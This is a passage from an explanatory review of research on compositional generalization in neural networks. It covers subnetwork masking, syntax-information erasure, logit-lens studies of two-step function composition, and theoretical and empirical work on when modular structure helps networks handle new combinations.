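| Parsing, full model | 99.8% | 55.3% | 0.1% |
| Parsing, indirect-object subnetwork | 94.3% | 91.2% | |
| Parsing, subject subnetwork | 98.3% | | 12.4% |

The subnetworks for indirect objects kept most of the original ability and raised accuracy on the new pattern to above 90 per cent. The results for subjects were worse and less stable. In translation, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was nearly 19 percentage points.

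### The kind of solution the subnetworks use

High accuracy could come from a rule for attaching phrases to nouns or from something less general, so Kumon and Yanaka also examined how the subnetworks reached their answers. They used LEACE at every layer to remove information about syntax, such as where phrases begin and end or which word depends on which. Like amnesic probing, LEACE erases what a linear classifier could read.

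When Kumon and Yanaka removed all information about phrase boundaries, the indirect-object subnetworks fell close to zero accuracy in both tasks. Removing only the information about modified indirect objects lowered accuracy much less. A subnetwork that solved these sentences by working out which phrase belongs to the indirect object should have failed without that information. They conclude that the subnetworks use syntax but also rely on a solution that is partly non-compositional.

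This conclusion depends on how thoroughly the method removed the information. The researchers trained classifiers to recover it afterwards, and these almost always failed to get any sentence completely right. But one mislabelled word per sentence is enough to produce that result, so useful information may have remained. A second check showed more clearly that the removal had not simply destroyed the signals, because the edited models could still support word-by-word translation. For the full model, accuracy on this check fell only from 90.1 to 88.8 per cent when phrase information was missing.

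For subjects, by contrast, removing the information about modified subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as removing all phrase information, so the subnetwork seems to have used the relevant syntax when it succeeded. Removing the information about modified *direct objects* improved accuracy considerably, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the subnetwork had fitted the familiar position too closely, which interfered with a more general ability to handle modifiers.

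They also trained masks on versions of the model saved during training. In translation, the indirect-object subnetwork kept improving until training ended at 500 epochs, while the full model's accuracy on the new pattern hardly rose. The part of the subnetwork's accuracy that remained when syntax was removed was roughly constant after epoch 200. The model therefore seems to have learned the non-compositional solution first and developed its use of syntax gradually.

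### What training on the new pattern does to the conclusion

Each mask was trained on sentences with a structure that the full model had not seen in training. The 91 per cent accuracy therefore shows that the mask works on new sentences with a structure it was trained on, not that the subnetwork can handle a combination new to both the mask and the full model. It also shows that some of the weights the model learned from familiar sentences are enough to handle the new structure, if the mask is trained on examples of that structure.

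Even this claim needs caution, because Kumon and Yanaka masked individual weights, which gives the search more room to create behavior the original model lacks than masking neurons would. Bhaskar and colleagues masked whole heads partly because finer masks can produce subnetworks that behave very differently from the original model. The search may therefore have assembled a partial solution that the full model never had in a usable form, and it could also have produced the non-compositional part of that solution.

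Some results suggest that the mask was not solely responsible for the subnetworks' performance. The full translation model already solved 47 per cent of the indirect-object sentences, so it had some ability before mask training began. The same procedure reached only 12.4 per cent on subjects in parsing, so mask training can't produce arbitrary behaviour. The subnetworks also stayed accurate on familiar structures, although the masks had not been trained on them.

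Translation with modified subjects is the hardest case to interpret, because the full model translated none of these sentences correctly, while the subnetwork translated 57 per cent correctly. The full model may have contained a working procedure that other weights overrode, which fits the improvement after removing information about direct objects. Alternatively, the mask may have created most of the ability. One could train a mask in the same way on a model trained without phrases like "on the table" in any position. If that subnetwork also reached 57 per cent, the original model's knowledge of modifiers would have contributed little. One could also test the subject subnetwork on indirect objects and the indirect-object subnetwork on subjects, since a general rule for modifiers should work for both.

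Kumon and Yanaka found evidence that doesn't depend on a mask by changing the training data. They added sentences in which relative clauses, such as "who is in the room", modified direct and indirect objects. The full model's accuracy on indirect objects modified by prepositional phrases improved by about 40 per cent in both tasks. After they removed the relevant syntactic information, accuracy was only slightly higher than before the change, so most of the gain depended on syntax. The model could therefore learn to use syntax more consistently when its training data showed that indirect objects can take modifiers. Kumon and Yanaka caution that these results, from small models trained on artificial sentences, may not carry over to larger models.

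### Later work

Kumon and Yanaka cite two studies from 2024 that also found generalizing subnetworks, one for compositional generalization and one for rules based on the hierarchical structure of sentences. Work building on Zhang and colleagues has mostly tried to find good subnetworks without examples from the test set. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian, in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution (Student Abstract)*, train a network to keep only the features it reuses across several training domains. *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* sorts a network's parameters by how stable they are across distributions and leaves out the variable ones when training the network to generalize. It reports improvements to several existing training methods on DomainBed, a standard set of tests. Both methods train a network to generalize, so they can't show what an ordinary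 network already contains.

*Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle* addresses combination more directly, by examining whether a network's modules for particular classes can be isolated and recombined. It trains sparse networks that recognise only certain classes, with high accuracy, and are deliberately uncertain about all the others. Without that uncertainty, a subnetwork that confidently called every unfamiliar image a cat would ruin the combined prediction. Combining a cat detector with a dog detector is still simpler than carrying out "jump twice", because the detectors can work side by side, whereas "twice" has to operate on the output of "jump".

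## Whether modular structure makes a network generalize

The experiments on SCAN and on translation tested whether a subnetwork still works on new combinations, not whether a network that splits its task into parts handles them better than one that doesn't. Some networks with separate parts clearly fail on new combinations, and there is weaker evidence that some networks succeed without separate parts.

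### Separate parts that still fail

A Bayesian network, which combines prior probabilities with evidence, makes a simple example. Suppose one part of it identifies an object's shape and another its colour, and the parts share nothing. The network has learned that 99 per cent of objects are red and 1 per cent are blue. Its colour sensor reads "blue" for 90 per cent of blue objects and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of red ones. When it meets a blue circle and the sensor reads "blue", the probability that the object really is blue is

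0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

So the network answers "red circle". Deleting the colour part would leave the shape part untouched, so the structure is as compositional as it could be. The network makes this error because it weighs a weak signal against a strong expectation. It would make the same mistake about a blue square, so the new combination doesn't cause the error. The network is right about colour 99 per cent of the time overall, so ordinary training would do little to correct the error.

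Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that trained networks can fail in a subtler way. They built networks in which one module received only x₁, another received only x₂, and later layers combined the results. They trained these networks to learn the bell-shaped function exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)) on points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign, then tested them on points where the signs differed.

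Most of the networks learned to square each input and add the squares, which works everywhere. But in one setting about two or three networks in 20 learned modules that squared the input and kept its sign, so that −0.6 became −0.36. Their later layers then ignored the sign of the sum. A simplified version of this solution gives the following outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum, if modules square | Output | Sum, if modules keep the sign | Output |
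|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | −0.72 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, and both keep the two inputs in separate modules. An ablation test would not distinguish them. Qian and colleagues left out the five highest and five lowest errors when they averaged over the 20 networks, so their averages do not show these failures.

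### Right answers without a visible intermediate step

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the intermediate step in how models answer two-step questions. For example, a model given the film *Cape Fear* had to produce its director's birth year. It could first find the director, Martin Scorsese, and then his birth year, 1942. In the notation y = g(f(x)), x is the film, f gives the director and g gives the director's birth year.

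Some of the 18 tasks of this form were about books, parks or companies. Others involved finding a word's opposite and translating that into Spanish ("bogus", "authentic", "auténtico"), or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and didn't name the steps.

Knowing both steps didn't guarantee the right final answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the questions for which a model got each step right separately and counted how often it got the combination wrong. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, this "compositionality gap" ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on the task. They also measured the gap in other models on four of the tasks:

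| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better up to a point, but Llama 3 didn't improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

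To see how a model reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens. This method applies the model's output step to the activations after an earlier layer, which ranks words as if the model had to answer at that point. An intermediate answer such as "Scorsese" scores 1 if it ranks first and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. The highest score across layers measures how visible the intermediate step is.

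In Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, 12 tasks had enough correct answers to analyse. Most scores fell into two groups, with 82 per cent either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The opposite of the word was visible in nearly every correct answer to the Spanish task, while the director was almost never visible in correct answers about films. Khandelwal and Pavlick concluded that the model solves some questions compositionally and others directly. Accuracy depended little on which mechanism the model used for a task (r² = 0.22, meaning that one accounts for 22 per cent of the variation in the other).

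The geometry of the model's word embeddings best predicted which mechanism it used. Earlier work found that some relations between words correspond to a single shift, so that adding roughly the same vector to any country's embedding gives the embedding of its capital. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one shift from the question's words to the answer on 100 examples and tested it on the others. The better a single shift worked, the less visible the intermediate step was, with an r² of 0.65 in this model and an average of 0.66 across five models. This link was weaker (0.30) when they used another method to read the signals. The evidence also comes from only a dozen tasks and doesn't show that the geometry causes the model to use one mechanism or the other.

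Researchers tested whether the visible steps matter by transplanting the signal for the intermediate step from one question into another. In the tasks with opposites, this nearly eliminated the original answer and made the translation of the other word's opposite more likely. The effects were smaller for questions about companies. In arithmetic, the transplant seemed to carry over the other question's finished answer instead of its intermediate step.

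These results don't establish that a network can handle new combinations without separate parts. The logit lens only detects signals aligned with the model's output words, so the model could represent the director in another form. A film and its director's birth year may also have appeared together in the training text, so the model could recall the answer without combining anything. A shift that works for every country would extend to countries outside the examples, but not to a new pair of functions. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional mechanism to generalize better, but they didn't test this.

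### New combinations that are old functions

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six-letter strings, then tested them on function sequences that hadn't appeared in training. The functions included sorting the letters, shifting each letter one place along the alphabet, and extracting the vowels. "Direct" models learned only from the final outputs, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write out every intermediate result.

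Direct models often got 70 to 100 per cent of the new sequences right. But two different sequences can compute the same function. Sorting "cab" gives "abc", which shifts to "bcd". Shifting "cab" first gives "dbc", which also sorts to "bcd". The two orders agree on any string without a z, because only z wraps around to a when shifted. About 79 per cent of random six-letter strings contain no z, so a model that had learned only "sort, then shift" as a single function would get about that share of "shift, then sort" right, even if it could neither sort nor shift separately.

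Pruthi and colleagues counted sequences as composition equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1 per cent of strings, then varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Direct models got 4 per cent right when no test sequence had an equivalent and 70 per cent right when all of them did. But when sequences had to match on 95 per cent of strings to count as equivalent, direct models got 84 per cent right even with no equivalents in training, because many partial equivalents remained in the training set.

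Another experiment replaced the string functions with random one-to-one tables that swap each letter for another. Different sequences of these tables almost never compute the same function. Direct models got nothing right on new sequences, even with only two functions, while step-by-step models of the same kind were nearly perfect.

So a network without separate parts can pass a test of new combinations if the combinations are functions it has already learned. The direct models' success depended on that overlap, so it is weak evidence that structure is unnecessary. The same effect appeared when a pretrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters predicted the output of code. The model improved substantially when its additional training included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly otherwise. The researchers couldn't control other differences between those programs, and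 they don't claim that equivalence was the only cause.

### Why a module may learn the wrong thing

Jarvis and colleagues studied when training gives a module a useful speciality, using networks simple enough to analyse exactly. One of their datasets has eight objects, covering every combination of size, shape and colour. The network receives these three features along with a signal that identifies the object. It must produce actions that depend only on the features, and a memorised routine that differs for every object.

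A network could learn the feature-based actions from the features or by memorising each object. Memorising requires seeing all eight objects, while using the features takes far fewer examples. Three randomly chosen objects determine the rule 57 per cent of the time, and four determine it 91 per cent of the time. Three objects fall short only if two are opposites in every feature, such as a large red square and a small blue circle, because then the second adds no information. Jarvis and colleagues call a network's mapping systematic if it learns the feature-based part independently of the rest.

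They proved that a network without modules never does this on any dataset in the family they studied, although a purely feature-based solution exists. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights to reduce the loss, strengthens whatever inputs go together with the right output. "Large" always goes together with the identity signals of the four large objects, so training strengthens both routes at once. It follows from their set-up that the features' share of the final answer is

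2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + kr²)

where n is the number of features, k is the number of copies of the identity signal and r is its strength. With three features and three copies of strength 1, the share is 8/11, or 73 per cent, and the other 27 per cent comes from memorised identities. The network has nothing to contribute through the identity route for an object it has never met.

Giving each type of output its own hidden layers removed some of the interference, but identities still influenced the feature-based actions. Only a network that separated both the inputs and the outputs learned the systematic mapping.

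Jarvis and colleagues tested whether modular structure helps a network generalize, using images of three handwritten digits. A network had to name each digit and also choose the whole number they form from 1,000 options. A single convolutional network did poorly on new images, even at naming the digits. When the researchers split it into two streams, one for each type of answer, the stream that named the digits had almost no error on new images.

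The proofs apply to linear networks, whose units output the sum of their weighted inputs unchanged, and the definition of systematicity is strict, since any reliance on identities violates it. The designers also knew in advance where to divide the network. Jarvis and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. If a module meant to detect the color red is trained on many pictures of Ferraris, it may learn the features of the car instead. It would then detect cars when the task was to find a red ball. A mask could isolate this module, and removing it could spare every other ability, but the module still wouldn't detect red.

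### Modules that emerge in training

Engineers usually don't know the right division into modules, so it would help if training could find it. Qian and colleagues trained networks to take four numbers and output a different function of each. Ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs, but adding noise to the units in proportion to their activity produced four separate channels. Without noise, the second input can affect the first output in two ways that cancel exactly. Noise makes the cancellation imperfect, so keeping that input away from that output reduces the error.

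They then replaced the noise with a penalty that has a similar effect:

L = Σ w² h²

Here h is a unit's activity and w is the weight of one of its outgoing connections. The penalty is high for units that are both active and strongly connected. Penalizing the weights alone, as engineers commonly do, produced no modules. Training with dropout did produce modules, which suggests that Lepori and colleagues might have found a different degree of separation if they had trained their base models with it.

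Finding the modules takes a lot of data. Qian and colleagues estimate that if one function takes m examples to learn, discovering D separate functions takes on the order of D × mᴰ, because the network must learn that each output doesn't depend on the other inputs. With m = 10 and D = 4, that is 40,000 examples. A learner that knew the division beforehand might need about ten, since each example could be used to learn all four functions.

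Qian and colleagues ran the test outside the training range on different networks, with the modules built into the architecture. On the bell-shaped function, most of these modular networks were about as accurate on mixed signs as on the signs they had trained on. Fully connected networks were much worse on mixed signs, and so were networks with the same narrow link between their early and later layers but no separation of the inputs. The advantage therefore came from keeping the inputs apart. This is good evidence that a division that matches the task helps, but it doesn't show whether modules that emerge through the penalty would help as much.

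*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that modules are also sensitive to a network's shape. The researchers trained small networks to draw one picture each, such as a skull or a butterfly, from the coordinates of its pixels. After training, they repeatedly removed units that behaved almost the same as others in their layer and continued training the remaining units. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed cleaner patterns, many of them symmetrical.

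To score a network, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which the model answered yes. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero on all three test pictures, even though they kept the same number of weights, so the score depended more on which connections remained than on how many. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers and fell quickly with more or fewer. More complex pictures tended to need more layers.

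Their explanation is that modular solutions make up a small share of all the solutions that fit. For a task with P parts, a network with W units in each of L layers has a share of at most

W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

For two parts and ten units per layer, the bound is 0.9 with two layers and 0.009 with three. With three layers of 100 units, it is about 0.0001. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is coarse, and training could still often end at a small share of the solutions. They give further arguments that training should reach the modular solutions at the right size.

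The study's score doesn't measure generalization. A network scores well if its picture survives small changes to its weights, and each network draws only one picture. The study therefore provides evidence about when modules form, but it assumes, without testing it, that modules would help with new combinations.

### What else a network needs

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, sets out conditions under which correct answers on the training data guarantee correct answers on new combinations. His small example uses exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The task is to take the XOR of x₁ and x₂, call the result z, and then take the XOR of z and x₃:

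| x₁, x₂, x₃ | z | Answer | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Training |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | Training |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Training |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Training |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Training |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | Testing |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | Testing |

The network never receives z. Li's conditions, in plain words, are:

1. The network's steps match the task's steps. Here, one part combines x₁ and x₂, and another combines the result with x₃.
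2. No internal signal has two meanings. If the first part gives the same signal for two training examples, z must be the same in both.
3. No meaning has two signals. Whenever z is the same, the first part gives the same signal.

The training data must also cover every input that each part will receive in testing, as it does in the example. For the test input 1, 0, 0, the first part receives the pair (1, 0), which it also received in the third row, and the second part receives z = 1 with x₃ = 0, which it also received in the second row.

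The third condition matters even when the parts are separate and correctly connected. Suppose the first part signals A for the pair (0, 1) and B for (1, 0), although z is 1 for both. In training, B occurs only with x₃ = 1, so the second part is never trained on B with x₃ = 0. The test input 1, 0, 0 produces that combination, and nothing in training leads the network to the right answer for it.

The second condition depends on the training data. If we remove the fifth and sixth rows, the answer equals x₂ in all the remaining rows. The first part can then pass on x₂, which is 0 in both the first row (where z is 0) and the third (where z is 1). A network that does this fits the training data but gets both test inputs wrong.

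Li trained such networks 25 times in each setup. When all the conditions were met, the networks got both test inputs right every time. When any one condition was missing, they still got all the training examples right but both test inputs wrong. One of these versions had the correct structure and training data and lacked only the noise and activity penalty that Li used to merge redundant signals. Li attributes the zero accuracy, which is worse than guessing, to the difficulty of XOR, so the contrast would probably be smaller on other tasks.

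His theorem, which he also checked with proof-verification software, covers only when generalization is guaranteed, so a network that violates a condition may still generalize by luck or because of some other bias in its training. Satisfying the first condition requires knowing the structure of the task, which is rarely possible for natural language or photographs.

The conditions explain why Qian and colleagues' modular networks failed. The bell-shaped function depends only on the square of each input, so 0.6 and −0.6 have the same effect on it. But the modules that kept the sign turned 0.6 into 0.36 and −0.6 into −0.36. In training, the later layers had received two positive signals or two negative ones, but never one of each.

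Pruthi and colleagues' experiments show why coverage matters even for networks that compute intermediate results. They measured how much the position of each function differs between training and testing by the KL divergence. Suppose sorting comes first in 90 per cent of training sequences and shifting in the other 10 per cent, and the proportions are reversed in testing. The divergence for the first position is

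0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

The divergence is infinite if a function comes first in testing but never did in training. As the average divergence over all positions grew, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models also did worse on sequences much shorter or longer than those in training. They had learned to write out the result of every function, but they couldn't reliably apply a familiar function in an unfamiliar position. This may be because the network has a separate copy of the function for each position, as the networks that learned addition twice had a separate copy of addition for each pair of numbers. Pruthi and colleagues studied only sequences of functions, so it is unclear how well their measure would work for tasks with a more complex structure.

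### What a positive result licenses

Suppose a network trained on Inside-Contact passes the subnetwork and ablation tests for both subroutines, and the random-weight and random-removal controls come out as they should. For new inputs, this supports the following expectations:

- On new images of the kinds used in the tests, the network should still be able to solve Contact cases without the Inside subnetwork, and Inside cases without the Contact subnetwork.
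- Changing only the weights of the Inside subnetwork should do little damage to Contact on such images.
- If the network fails on a new combination, a complete lack of separate parts is an unlikely explanation. Researchers should look first at what the parts respond to and how later layers combine them.

It leaves these questions open:

- Does the Inside subnetwork detect the relation itself, or a cue that happened to accompany it in the training images?
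- Does the intact network signal "inside" in the same way whether or not the shapes touch, or did mask training create this consistency?
- Can later layers use the signal in a new rule? One could train a network on Inside-Contact and Number-Contact, then test it on Inside-Number.
- Would a network that fails the ablation test do any worse? To find out, researchers could train many networks on the same task and check whether those with larger ablation gaps are more accurate on held-out combinations.
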